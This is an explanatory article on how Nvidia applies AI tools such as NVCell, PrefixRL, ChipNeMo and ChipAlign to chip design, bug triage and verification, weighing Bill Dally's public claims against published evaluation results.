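# How Nvidia uses AI to explore chip designs, handle bugs and verify its GPUs

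## How a GPU is designed and checked

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does a great many simple calculations at once. GPUs originally drew images for video games, and today they also do much of the computing for large AI systems. Nvidia, the American company that leads the GPU market, designs its chips and has other firms, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, make them. Its engineers decide what a chip will contain, describe its circuits in code, check that code and turn it into the shapes that the factory prints on silicon.

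Nvidia now uses AI in much of this work. At the company's GTC conference in March 2026, chief scientist Bill Dally gave examples including exploring design options, handling bug reports and verifying designs. Engineers did all of these jobs long before AI, and one small piece of a chip is enough to show how.

In an invented example, a queue holds requests for data on their way from a GPU's processing cores to its memory. The cores add requests at one end, and the memory controller removes them from the other in the same order. The queue must never overflow. If a core adds a request when the queue is full, the new request overwrites an old one, and another core waits for data that never arrives.

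### From architecture to tape-out

The architecture of a chip is its high-level plan: which units it has, how many, how large, and how they connect. The architect has to choose how many slots the queue has. Eight slots take little space and power, but they fill up whenever memory responds slowly, which leaves the cores idle. Sixty-four slots almost never fill up, so most of them waste silicon. The architect therefore runs typical workloads through a rough performance model. If the cores lose 6% of their cycles with 8 slots, 1% with 16 and 0.9% with 32, then 16 is the sensible choice.

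Engineers call this weighing of speed, power and area *design-space exploration*. It gets hard because the choices interact. For example, a larger cache sends fewer requests to memory, so eight slots might be enough after all. Ten choices with four values each give 4^10 combinations, or about a million designs, which is too many to study closely.

The next step is the functional model, a program that behaves as the finished chip should. Dally calls Nvidia's version the F model. For the queue, it is a few lines of ordinary software that add items to the back of a list, take them from the front, and reject new ones when the list holds sixteen. It doesn't model the clock or the wires. Engineers use its output as the correct answer when they check the real circuit.

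The circuit starts as register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually written in Verilog or SystemVerilog. RTL describes what a circuit does in each clock cycle, and a register is a small store that keeps its bits from one cycle to the next. The queue's RTL needs sixteen slots of storage, an address for the next write, an address for the next read, a count of the items inside, and two signals that mean "full" and "empty". In a lesson on queues from ZipCPU, a tutorial site for circuit designers, a write goes ahead only if the full signal is off, and a read only if the empty signal is off. The queue therefore works correctly only if the full signal switches on in the right cycle.

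*A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps after the RTL is written. Software turns the RTL into a network of logic gates. Engineers then plan where the chip's main blocks will go, place the gates, distribute the clock signal, route the wires and check the layout against the factory's rules. They do this with commercial programs called EDA (electronic design automation) tools. The finished design then goes to the factory, a step called tape-out. In practice, a fault at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

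Nvidia keeps its GPU designs secret, but it has published a smaller design, the Nvidia Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), whose files follow the same stages. The NVDLA repository contains RTL, a software model, scripts for producing the gates, code for testing and a spreadsheet for estimating performance. NVDLA's *Integrator's Manual* refers engineers to that spreadsheet for comparing configurations, which is a very small-scale form of architecture choice.

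### Simulation, formal verification and emulation

Design verification means checking, before manufacture, that the RTL matches its specification. Suppose a timing mistake makes the queue's "full" signal switch on one cycle late. If a core adds a request during that cycle, the queue accepts a seventeenth request when it has only sixteen slots.

Most teams look for such mistakes mainly by simulation, which means running the RTL in software on chosen inputs and comparing its behaviour with what they expect. The verification engineer writes a testbench, the code around the design that feeds it inputs and checks its outputs. Engineers set some inputs by hand, and a program draws the rest at random within legal limits. Nvidia's guide to testing NVDLA includes random tests as well as fixed ones, which progress from simple data copying through extreme sizes to real neural networks. The testbench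 compares the results with those of a reference model and records coverage, a measure of which situations the tests have reached.

A simulation with random inputs can run for a very long time without triggering the bug in the queue. Suppose that in each cycle the cores add a request with probability 1/4 and the memory controller removes one with probability 3/4. On average, the queue then grows in 1 of every 16 cycles and shrinks in 9, so each fill level is about nine times rarer than the one below it. All 16 slots are full in roughly one cycle in a quadrillion (10^15). At a million simulated cycles a second, reaching that state would take decades.

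A good engineer knows this and writes a test that stops the memory controller for twenty cycles while the cores keep adding requests. This exposes the mistake at once. If the test lets the cores pause between requests, the queue still fills but the mistake doesn't appear. Simulation checks only the cases that somebody thought of or that came up by chance.

Trying every case would take too long. A circuit with 100 one-bit registers has 2^100 possible states, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and a machine that checked a billion states a second would need about 40 trillion years to get through them. The invented queue has even more registers, since its sixteen slots of 32 bits each need 512 bits for storage alone. Not every state can occur in practice, but working out which ones can is part of the problem.

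Formal verification reasons about many states together instead of testing them one at a time. The engineer writes a property, such as "the queue never holds more than sixteen items", and a mathematical search either proves that it always holds or finds a case where it fails. One property in YosysHQ's *Getting started*, a manual for an open-source formal tool, requires a queue's item count to match the distance between its write and read addresses. For a faulty version of the queue, the tool returns a counterexample, a cycle-by-cycle record of the signals that lead to the failure. The record shows seventeen additions in a row with no removal, a sequence nobody had to guess in advance. In *Formal verification isn't scary* (2026), a verification blogger recommends the method for queues because it covers every fill level, and adds that a sixteen-slot queue is small enough for the proof to be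 practical.

On larger blocks, formal tools can run out of time or memory as the number of states grows, so engineers often settle for a bounded check. *Introduction to ASIC Formal Verification* (Peters, 2026) describes this as a check in which the tool examines longer and longer runs until it finds a counterexample or reaches a limit on cycles. With a limit of ten cycles, the faulty queue passes because the overflow takes seventeen cycles to occur.

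A proof also covers only the properties that somebody wrote down, however much computing power is available. For example, a queue that refuses every request never overflows, so it satisfies the property but is useless. The engineer has to write further properties, such as that requests come out in order and that a queue with room accepts new ones.

Both methods are too slow for a whole GPU running real software, so engineers use emulation, in which they load the design onto special hardware that imitates its circuits. According to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, these machines can run actual programs and operating systems on designs of more than a billion gates. An engineer can start the GPU's driver software and render part of a game before the chip exists. But emulation is still testing, so it can miss bugs. If the game never keeps memory busy enough to fill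 the queue, the late signal does no harm and nobody sees it.

Even together, the three methods do not guarantee a working product. *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), from Siemens's chip-software business, Siemens EDA, describes chips whose properties pass and whose software starts up in emulation, but that still fail under real conditions because of interactions between hardware, software and power. Engineers therefore have to judge when the evidence is good enough to tape out. When Nvidia released a new configuration of NVDLA in April 2018, it said that the design passed many tests but that coverage had not yet reached tape-out quality.

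### Handling a bug report

Suppose the queue's own tests miss the late signal, and weeks later a test of the whole GPU fails overnight. The automatic report gives the test's name, the cycle in which the output first differed from the functional model, and one wrong patch of colour in an image, but it does not mention the queue.

Someone must then triage the bugs, which means sorting the reports, judging their cause and urgency, and assigning each to a person. *VCDiag* (Luu, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual routine, in which an engineer isolates the failing test, reads the logs, and compares waveforms (recordings of how signals changed over time) with the specification, at first only to narrow the fault down to a likely module. In the invented case, the engineer suspects the unit that computes colours, finds that it worked correctly but received bad data, traces the data back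 to memory, and sees that a request disappeared from the queue. The report then goes to the queue's designer. Thirty other failures from the same night may have the same cause, and if nobody notices, several people will spend the day on one bug.

Luu and colleagues planted about 1,600 artificial bug scenarios in an open processor design and collected 308 gigabytes of waveform data. They trained a program on such data to identify the module containing the bug. Its first guess was right in 77% of cases, and the right module was among its top three guesses in 94%. That is a good result for simple bugs in a design of about 20,000 lines, but a commercial GPU is far larger and its bugs are more varied.

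### What verification costs

An engineer can fix a fault found before tape-out by changing a few lines of code and rerunning the tests. After tape-out, the fault is built into the chip, and fixing it can require a second round of manufacture, called a respin. The factory prints circuits through a set of masks, which work like stencils, and one set for a 3-nanometre chip costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. A respin also takes time, and the company can miss a whole product cycle.

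The fault is also harder to find once the chip has been made. In simulation, an engineer can look at any register in any cycle and repeat the run exactly. *Chat Debugging* (2026), a study of how people debug circuits with AI, notes that engineers can observe and control fewer signals in a manufactured chip and may be unable to reproduce the failure. Sometimes software can avoid the fault. For example, a driver could keep the cores from having more than fifteen requests waiting, with some loss of speed. If software can't avoid the fault, the company has to make the chip again.

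Respins are common. Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens, reported in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5% of respondents who work on custom chips had a first version good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The figure calls for some caution because Siemens sells verification software and some respins are planned. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, which also sells such tools, told Semiconductor Engineering for *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. Siemens also changed how it recruits respondents in 2024, and in *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) it warns against exact comparison with earlier years. That change does not affect the drop from 2024 to 2026.

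The same survey, which Siemens runs with Wilson Research Group, is the standard source on how much work verification takes. In Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), which had 604 participants, verification took roughly half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule. Zheng and colleagues repeat a higher estimate of 60 to 70%, but it covers development cost as well as schedule.

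Verification engineers spent 47% of their time on debugging, according to the 2024 edition, which Luu and colleagues cite. Designers spent about half of their working time on verification in that edition. GPUs may well need more verification than the average chip. In Siemens EDA's *Part 8* (2022), Foster wrote that processor projects often had five verification engineers for every designer, compared with an average of one to one across most of the industry. Dally called verification the "long pole" between the F model and tape-out, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised*.

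Nvidia is one of many companies trying AI in verification. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI beyond pilot projects, and debugging was among the leading uses. Only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across their verification work. Siemens counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI, so the 82.8% figure is weak evidence of how many participants use chatbots or agents.

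### The kinds of AI involved

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to choose actions that score well. Nvidia's NVCell, which lays out the smallest building blocks of a chip, uses this method in one of its parts. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that this part receives a reward each time it removes a violation of the factory's layout rules and a small penalty for each step, which favours fixing the layout in few steps. The choice of reward matters a great deal, because a program rewarded only for small area would shrink the invented queue to a single slot.

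A *language model* is an AI model that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing and code. It can answer questions, summarise a bug report or write a testbench. It can also give a fluent but wrong answer, or write a property that looks right but checks the wrong thing, so engineers still need simulators and formal tools to test what it writes.

A general model also hasn't been trained on a company's private documents. The company can train it further on them or use *retrieval*, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. If an engineer asks why the queue loses requests, retrieval could supply the queue's specification and old bug reports about similar blocks.

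An *agent* is a language model that runs tools, reads the results and chooses its next step. Given the failed overnight test, an agent might rerun it, search the log, open the waveform around the failing cycle, change a line of RTL and run the test again. Zheng and colleagues note that the code, logs and waveforms of a large design can exceed what a model can take in at once. An agent working on a real GPU therefore reads only parts of this material at a time, and much of its job is choosing which parts to read.

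## What Nvidia's chief scientist has said in public

Bill Dally, who leads about 300 researchers at Nvidia, discussed AI in chip design on stage at GTC in San Jose with Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research. That part of the conversation begins around 24 minutes into the video, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Dally described some tools that Nvidia already has, some work still in progress and one distant hope, but news reports did not always distinguish between these.

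### Tools in use

Nvidia builds its chips from a library of about 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells, which are small reusable circuits such as logic gates. It must redraw them whenever it moves to a new manufacturing process, a job that used to take eight people about ten months. PC Gamer quoted Dally as saying that the NVCell program now does it overnight on one GPU, and that its cells match or beat human designs in size, power and delay. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* calls the program "NB-Cell", probably a mishearing.

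PrefixRL, another reinforcement-learning program, searches for better arithmetic circuits, such as adders, which sum two numbers. Dally said the goal is an adder that is only just fast enough and otherwise as small and low in power as possible. He called the resulting circuits bizarre and said they were 20 or 30% better than human designs.

ChipNeMo and BugNeMo are language models that Nvidia trained further on its own documents, including the RTL of every GPU it has designed. Dally's main example was a junior designer who can ask ChipNeMo how a texture unit (the part of a GPU that applies images to surfaces) works, instead of interrupting a senior colleague. Computer Weekly reported that ChipNeMo also summarises bug reports and routes them to the right designers. Going by the names, that sounds more like BugNeMo's job, but the coverage of the conversation doesn't explain how Nvidia divides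 the work between the two.

Dally had made much the same case for ChipNeMo in 2023, with more caution. He told IEEE Spectrum that making designers even 5% more productive would be "a huge win", but Nvidia could not yet claim that gain. Some volunteers at the company were using ChipNeMo, but it wasn't ready for the large, long trial needed to show its worth. Dally expected the earliest gains to come from bug reports, because the model could summarize many pages of test data in a paragraph. He also argued that the makers of EDA tools could not build the same thing, because they lacked Nvidia's thirty years of design documents and code.

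By 2026 Dally described ChipNeMo as a working tool and said that helping junior designers was one of its biggest benefits. But the coverage includes no percentage, user count or results from a large trial, so it doesn't show whether Nvidia ever reached the 5%. Dally had already argued in 2023 that the model could save senior designers' time by answering their juniors' questions. His later remark may be based on three years of experience or may largely repeat his original reasoning.

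### Verification

Nvidia wants to shorten the time between the F model and tape-out. Dally said verification is the "long pole" there, so the company is "looking at how we can use AI to prove the designs work more quickly". In the published quotations, he names no tool for this and gives no result. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia uses AI for verification. That may well be true of some teams, but in the words it quotes, Dally describes a goal that Nvidia is still working toward.

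What he meant by "prove" is also unclear. To a verification engineer, the word suggests formal verification. AI could help there by writing properties for the queue, or by suggesting intermediate steps when a proof runs out of memory. But people also use "prove" to mean giving any convincing evidence, in which case AI might write simulation tests or sort the overnight failures. Tom's Hardware added that AI cannot yet take responsibility for the whole process and that Nvidia still has to emulate its designs.

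In a lecture at the National University of Singapore, transcribed as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally said that Nvidia keeps its GPUs programmable because nobody knows when the next clever algorithm will appear. Architects have to plan a chip for software that doesn't exist yet. If verification before tape-out took less time, Nvidia would save on wages, and architects could settle the plan later, with less to guess.

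### Architecture exploration

The coverage is least reliable on architecture. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's agents run large numbers of experiments, evaluate different design directions and narrow down the options. If so, agents already do much of the design-space exploration that engineers once did. This would be a bigger change than anything else in Dally's account, but the article includes no quotation from him to support it.

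The other reports don't fill the gap. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* lists exploring "novel layouts" among five uses of AI but gives details of only the other four. A layout usually means the physical arrangement of circuits, which comes well after the architecture. PC Gamer wrote that Nvidia uses agents to explore different ways of designing chips, but the quotation that follows is about PrefixRL. PrefixRL does explore designs, though only for small circuits whose job is already fixed. For example, it can change the internal design of an adder but not how many adders the GPU contains.

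Dean, however, did say something very close to the Tom's Hardware description, but about research on AI models. Dally had asked him how close the field was to a model that could run experiments and train its own successor. Dean replied that it was not quite there yet, but that a researcher can already ask a system in plain language to explore new distillation algorithms, which are ways of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that the system will then "go off and do those experiments". Tom's Hardware may have applied this remark to chip design, or it may have paraphrased a comment by Dally that the other outlets left out.

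The two reports also differ on the use of AI to place gates and route wires. Tom's Hardware listed this among Nvidia's uses of AI, whereas Computer Weekly attributed the point to Dean, who cited Google's AlphaChip research. The claim about Nvidia has some independent support, because an earlier Tom's Hardware article covers a talk in which Dally described using neural networks to find where a chip's wiring is likely to be congested. I would want the same kind of support before accepting the claim about architecture.

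When Dally connected agents with GPU architecture at GTC, he was talking about the future. No published quotation has him claiming that agents choose between architectures today. In Singapore, he described how designers make that choice. He said they have to set fixed ratios, such as how much data the memory can deliver for each calculation the chip can do. If a program needs a different ratio, the arithmetic units sit idle while the memory is busy. He called good architecture an art, and did not mention any AI tool in that answer.

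### An AI that designs a whole GPU

Dally said he would love to ask an AI for a new GPU, go skiing for a couple of days and come back to a finished design, but that this was a long way off. He expects such a system to have a master agent directing specialised agents, which would negotiate the architecture with one another. Computerworld's *What’s coming next for LLMs and AI agents?* (2026) mentions agents that create particular functions on the chip and others that fix bugs, with more rounds of work if the results are poor. Dally compared this to the meetings that Nvidia's engineers hold now.

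For the invented queue, an agent responsible for the cores might request 32 slots, and one responsible for chip area might propose 8. The master agent could order a simulation and choose 16. Designing a real GPU involves a vast number of such decisions, and another agent's change to the cache could require reconsidering the queue's size.

Dally's lecture suggests another reason why the goal is distant. He recalled building a custom bioinformatics chip with a doctoral student, and said the Verilog for its central calculation would take an afternoon to write. The hard part was everything around it, including the memory system and the on-chip network. An AI that can write one good block has therefore done the easier part of the job. Hardware design "still requires substantial human creativity", he said in Singapore, according to NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally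 for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026).

### How much weight the statements can bear

Dally runs Nvidia's research and knows these tools first-hand, so his statements are good evidence that the tools exist and that Nvidia sees verification time and senior designers' time as scarce. They are much weaker evidence of how far AI has changed the work as a whole, because the figures he gave at GTC cover only two narrow tasks, cell layout and arithmetic circuits.

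According to the summary published with the lecture transcript, designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years. Porting the cell library the old way took 80 person-months, or about 6.7 person-years, which is roughly 0.2% of that total. If everyone involved became 5% more productive, which was the goal in 2023, Nvidia would save about 140 person-years on each GPU, some twenty times as much labour as the overnight port saves. The port may matter more for the schedule, since other engineers may have to wait for the finished cells, but Dally gave no figure for that.

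Dally's short remarks on stage also leave out details. In an earlier talk, quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU-powered AI is creating chips with 'better than human design'*, he said that the port took a couple of GPUs a few days and left 8% of the cells for people to finish, which would be 240 in a library of 3,000. NVIDIA's *Silicon Express Lanes* also quotes him on a few challenging cells that engineers had to design by hand. His quoted remarks from 2026 concern a later version of NVCell and don't mention leftover cells. Perhaps the program now completes all of them, or he skipped the detail. The remarks also omit what it took to build the tool, and SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims AI Made This 10-Month Job Accomplishable In One Night* noted that nobody outside Nvidia knows how long NVCell took to develop.

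Dally was also speaking at his own company's conference, and Nvidia sells the GPUs that run such AI, which is a reason to treat the favourable numbers with care. It makes his less flattering statements easier to believe. He admitted in 2023 that Nvidia had no productivity gain to claim yet, and said in 2026 that automatic GPU design is far away.

In Singapore he said frankly that the approach behind SCNN, an experimental AI accelerator, turned out to be almost exactly the wrong one. There is no mention in the coverage of the GTC conversation of an AI design tool that Nvidia tried and dropped, though a research group of 300 people has very probably had some.

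## Engineers' ratings of the ChipNeMo assistant

Dally gave no figures for ChipNeMo at GTC, but Nvidia had already published some in *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues, 2023), a paper he co-wrote. It describes how they built the model and how the company's engineers rated its answers. The tests compare ChipNeMo with other models from 2023, so they are good evidence of the value of specialized training at the time but much weaker evidence of its value now.

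### How Nvidia built it

The team started from LLaMA2, a family of general language models that Meta released in 2023. The largest has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. LLaMA2 had 32,000 tokens, and an unusual chip term could take several, so the team added about 9,000 for such terms. They set each new token's starting values to the average of the values LLaMA2 already had for its pieces. The new tokens reduced the number needed for Nvidia's text by only 1.6 to 3.3%.

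Next the team continued LLaMA2's original training on about 24 billion tokens. Over 90% of these came from inside Nvidia, including RTL, test code, specifications, manuals and bug reports. The rest came from Wikipedia and public code, which the team hoped would preserve the model's general abilities. Nvidia has far more design code than documentation, so to help the model understand the subject, the team used the documentation nearly twice on average and only about half of the design code.

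Each training step used 256 stretches of text of 4,096 tokens each, or about a million tokens in total, so 23,200 steps covered about 24 billion. Training the 70-billion-parameter model (70B) on Nvidia's own material took 20,500 GPU hours, about 1.2% of the 1,720,320 that Meta's original training had taken. On 128 GPUs, the number Liu and colleagues used, this takes a little under a week.

The training had to change the model's parameters in small steps. When the team multiplied the learning rate, which sets the size of those steps, by 60 in an experiment on the 7B version, the average score on multiple-choice chip questions fell from 49.8% to 25.5%. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, the model did barely better than guessing. The team also tried LoRA, a popular shortcut that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. LoRA raised the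 13B model's chip score from 47.1% to 49.6% at best, while training all the parameters raised it to 57.7%.

At this point the model could continue a document but was not much use for answering requests, so the team trained it on example conversations, a step called instruction tuning. They trained the 70B version on 56,000 general examples and 1,400 about chip design. A separate model had scored the example answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. ChipNeMo learned which kinds of answers received which scores, so that it could later generate answers like the high-scoring ones.

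The last part was retrieval, which needed a search model that could handle Nvidia's vocabulary. The team generated 3,000 training examples automatically. A language model took a random passage from the internal documents and wrote a question that the passage answers. An existing search program then found other passages that looked relevant, and the language model removed any that also answered the question. From these examples, the search model learned to rank the right passage above the similar ones. In tests it did twice as well as before this training, and 30% better than another standard search model.

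### Four sizes and two rating scales

Reports often mix up the versions of ChipNeMo because Nvidia announced one and published results for others. Dally's August 2023 slides, *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design*, showed it built on an Nvidia model with 43 billion parameters. IEEE Spectrum gave the same size two months later. Nvidia's announcement, Merritt's *Silicon Volley*, also gave that size but then quoted results for a version with 13 billion parameters.

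The first version of the paper tested only LLaMA2-based models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The final version added the 70B model, whose scores are the best known. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* mentions the 7B and 13B models but not the 70B one.

The rating scale changed too. Engineers gave the 13B chatbot 7.4 out of 10 in the first version, and the 70B chatbot about 6 out of 7 in the final version. Both tests included Meta's chatbot, LLaMA2-70B-Chat. With retrieval, it also scored 7.4 out of 10 in the first test but only 3.86 out of 7 in the second, which is lower even after allowing for the different scales. The raters may have become stricter, or the set-up may have changed, so the two tests' scores aren't comparable.

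### The chatbot's ratings

Nvidia's designers used internal documents to write 88 questions about chip specifications, test procedures and the software that assembles a design's files. One question was what a certain buffer is for, and the answer was that it reorders data that memory returns in a different order from the requests. For each question, the designers also recorded a reference answer and the passage that supports it. The search model had to find that passage among 67,000, and passed its eight best matches to the chatbot.

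The table gives the average ratings out of 7. For results with retrieval, the last two columns give separate averages depending on whether the search found the right passage.

| Model | No retrieval | With retrieval | Passage found | Passage missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.84 | 4.52 | 4.77 | 4.04 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 1.81 | 3.86 | 4.18 | 3.22 |
| LLaMA2-70B, Nvidia's general chat tuning | 1.99 | 3.46 | 3.68 | 3.00 |
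| ChipNeMo-70B, general chat tuning | 5.12 | 5.68 | 6.02 | 4.78 |
| ChipNeMo-70B, chip examples added | 4.80 | 5.26 | 5.58 | 4.39 |

The third and fourth rows give the fairest comparison, because both models started as LLaMA2-70B and had the same chat tuning, and only ChipNeMo had extra training on Nvidia's data. That training raised the rating by 3.1 points without retrieval and 2.2 points with it. ChipNeMo without retrieval also scored higher than GPT-4 with it. Retrieval improved GPT-4's rating three times as much as ChipNeMo's, presumably because the passages gave GPT-4 more new information.

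The score of 6.0 that Nvidia highlighted covers only questions where the search succeeded. The same model averaged 5.68 over all the questions. Judging by the averages, the search succeeded about 73% of the time. The best version was instruction-tuned without chip examples. Adding them lowered the score, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the scoring model had rated the chip examples inaccurately.

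I trust the ranking more than the size of the gaps, because Nvidia's staff wrote the questions and rated the answers. The first version of the paper lists the same four people as designing the chatbot, supplying training examples, writing the test and running the evaluation. They may well have been fair, but they knew what a good Nvidia answer sounds like, and the model had learned to write that way from Nvidia's documents.

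The questions were also easier than real ones. Every answer was somewhere in the document collection, and the designers took the specification questions directly from passages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that engineers more often ask things that no single passage answers. In one of their examples, the search found a passage that named the right support group but didn't identify it as the kind of group the question asked about.

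These results don't measure time saved. The paper cites internal studies in which up to 60% of a typical designer's time went on debugging and checklist work, so there was plenty of time to save. But a good answer might spare a senior colleague half an hour or just repeat what the junior designer would have found in a minute. Merritt reported that the prototype helped many engineers find technical documents quickly, which a good search engine also does. To measure the gain, Nvidia would have had to give the assistant to some teams and not others, and compare how long similar work took them.

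### Writing scripts for chip tools

Engineers control many EDA tools through scripts, which are short programs that might list the slowest paths in a circuit or count the cells in one corner of a chip. Liu and colleagues tested ChipNeMo on scripts for two tools. One is Nvidia's in-house Python library for examining and editing designs. The other is a leading commercial program for timing analysis, which takes commands in the Tcl language.

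Easy and medium tasks needed a few lines of code, and a computer checked the results. A model passed a task if at least one of five attempts was right (Pass@5). Hard tasks came from engineers' real work and needed tens of lines, and engineers rated a single attempt at each from 0 to 10.

| Task | GPT-4 | LLaMA2-70B-Chat | ChipNeMo-70B | ChipNeMo-70B with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, easy | 0% | 0% | 49% | 77% |
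| Python, medium | 0% | 0% | 32% | 36% |
| Python, hard (out of 10) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Tcl, easy | 20% | 7% | 45% | 84% |
| Tcl, medium | 52% | 4% | 56% | 85% |
| Tcl, hard (out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.8 |

GPT-4 was good at Python in 2023, but it failed every easy and medium task on the Python tool because the tool's library is private. One sample task asks for the number of flip-flops (one-bit storage cells) in a rectangle on the chip. The solution fetches the top level of the design, calls a function named something like `cells_in_rectangle`, filters the result and prints its size. The logic is simple, but nobody can guess the exact function names, and they weren't in GPT-4's training data. The commercial tool has customers outside Nvidia, so some of its commands probably were. On the medium Tcl tasks, GPT-4 scored within four points of ChipNeMo without retrieval.

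The table doesn't include the most useful comparison, GPT-4 with the library's manual in its prompt. The first version of the paper has a partial substitute, in which the engineers added hand-picked explanations of the necessary functions to each hard task. With these, LLaMA2-70B did better than most of the other models on the Python tool but still did poorly on the Tcl one. Liu and colleagues attributed this to its general skill in Python and its lack of practice in Tcl. So for the Python tool, a good manual can also supply much of what ChipNeMo learned in training.

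Retrieval made ChipNeMo much better at short scripts and worse at long ones. A short script may depend on a single function, which the search can look up, but a long one needs many functions in the right order, and eight loosely related passages may hinder the model. I wouldn't read much into the exact drop, because the hard set in the first version had only ten tasks per tool, so one script could move the average by a whole point. The best score on hard tasks was 3.6 out of 10, so an engineer in 2023 could have used ChipNeMo for a first draft of a real script at most.

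### When the answer is wrong

A junior designer who asks ChipNeMo how a texture unit works would have trouble noticing a mistake in the answer. After Dally's GTC appearance, a PC Gamer writer hoped that Nvidia had a robust way to check for invented answers, but had no evidence either way. Dally had told IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that retrieval improved accuracy "quite a bit" and, more importantly, reduced invented answers.

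Retrieval helps because the model can work from a written source instead of memory, and a designer who sees the source can check the answer. But judging by the averages above, the search missed the right passage for about one question in four. In those cases, three of the four ChipNeMo-70B versions that Nvidia tested scored lower than their overall averages without retrieval. The wrong passages may have misled them, or those questions may have been harder. GPT-4 scored higher with the wrong passages than with none, perhaps because even a neighbouring passage explained some of the jargon.

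How much this matters depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose a right answer saves 20 minutes of a senior designer's time, and a wrong answer that nobody notices wastes two hours of a junior designer's. The assistant then saves time overall only if fewer than one answer in seven is wrong in this way. An average rating of 5.68 out of 7 doesn't show whether that is true, because a rater might give a 5 to an answer that is incomplete but harmless, and also to one that is mostly right but contains a bad instruction.

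Retrieval also works only if the model sticks to the passages, and ChipNeMo was not very good at that. In *ChipAlign*, a follow-up from Nvidia, Deng, Bai and Ren (2024) asked it how to build one part of a design with an internal tool. The prompt included passages from the manual and an instruction to admit when they were not enough. ChipNeMo made a mistake that a newcomer would believe. It named a real option but said that this option builds the part with all its dependencies, when it actually leaves them out.

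Part of the problem came from ChipNeMo's special training, which gave it knowledge of chips but made it worse at following instructions. On IFEval, a test of whether a model follows simple instructions such as giving exactly ten items, ChipNeMo-70B fully complied with 27.9% of prompts, compared with 43.2% for LLaMA2-70B-Chat.

### Merging two models

ChipAlign is a way of getting the obedience back without more training. ChipNeMo-70B and LLaMA2-70B-Chat have the same structure, so every table of parameters in one has a counterpart in the other. ChipAlign blends each pair. It first divides each table W by its overall size ‖W‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which puts both tables on a sphere of radius 1. It then moves along the arc between them:

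W̄_merged = [sin(λθ) / sin θ] · W̄_chip + [sin((1 − λ)θ) / sin θ] · W̄_chat

The bar marks a table after the division, θ is the angle between the two tables, and λ sets how close the result is to ChipNeMo. The method then multiplies the result by ‖W_chip‖^λ · ‖W_chat‖^(1−λ) to restore a suitable size.

The arc matters because an ordinary weighted average falls inside the sphere. If two tables are at right angles and λ is 0.6, the average 0.6 · W̄_chip + 0.4 · W̄_chat has a length of only 0.72. The formula's weights of 0.81 and 0.59 keep the length at 1. Deng and colleagues used λ = 0.6 because it had worked best on two smaller models. The merge took 43 minutes on a 48-core CPU.

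On IFEval, the merged model fully complied with 54.3% of prompts, more than either of the models it was made from. It beat ChipNeMo by an average of 26.6 percentage points across four ways of scoring the test, and scored about the same as ChipNeMo on multiple-choice questions about chips.

Deng and colleagues then tested the models on 39 practical questions from Nvidia's hardware engineers, with retrieved passages in the prompt. LLaMA2-70B-Chat scored 57.00 out of 100, ChipNeMo 66.75 and the merged model 74.25. When the questions included follow-ups, the scores were 30.25, 54.50 and 62.75. GPT-4 graded each answer against a reference answer, in steps of 25 points, so the test is less direct evidence of what engineers thought than the 2023 ratings. It is also small. The merged model was still weak on architecture questions, like Dally's about the texture unit, scoring 57.50, and 42.50 with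 follow-ups.

### Specialised or general models

In 2023 Nvidia had three reasons to train its own model. General models didn't know the company's designs, sending those designs to an outside provider was a security risk, and a small specialised model was cheaper to run than a large general one. The saving largely disappeared when ChipNeMo grew to 70 billion parameters. Nvidia can also avoid the security risk by running a general model on its own machines. The remaining reason is to teach the model about the company's designs, but retrieval can also supply at least part of that knowledge.

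Retrieval is more practical here because a new specification becomes available as soon as somebody adds it to the collection. A specially trained model needs retraining to learn the specification, and again whenever a better base model comes out. Training still works better when the answer depends on many documents at once, or when the search doesn't find the right document.

The 2023 results are consistent with this. ChipNeMo scored higher than GPT-4 when the answer depended on private knowledge missing from the prompt, but lower on bug summaries, where the prompt included the bug report. *ChipLingo* (2026) still cites ChipNeMo as evidence that general models need special training for EDA tools, but ChipNeMo was compared with the general models of 2023. Rerunning the 88 questions with a current general model and good retrieval would be far more informative.

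The closest recent test concerns writing RTL. In *ACE-RTL*, also from Nvidia, Deng, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32B model on 1.7 million examples generated from public designs. They compared it with GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet on a benchmark of Verilog problems. On three of the four kinds of task, it beat the better general model by less than two problems. For example, its pass rate was 49.7% against 49.5% when writing code from a specification, and 56.0% against 54.3% when fixing bugs.

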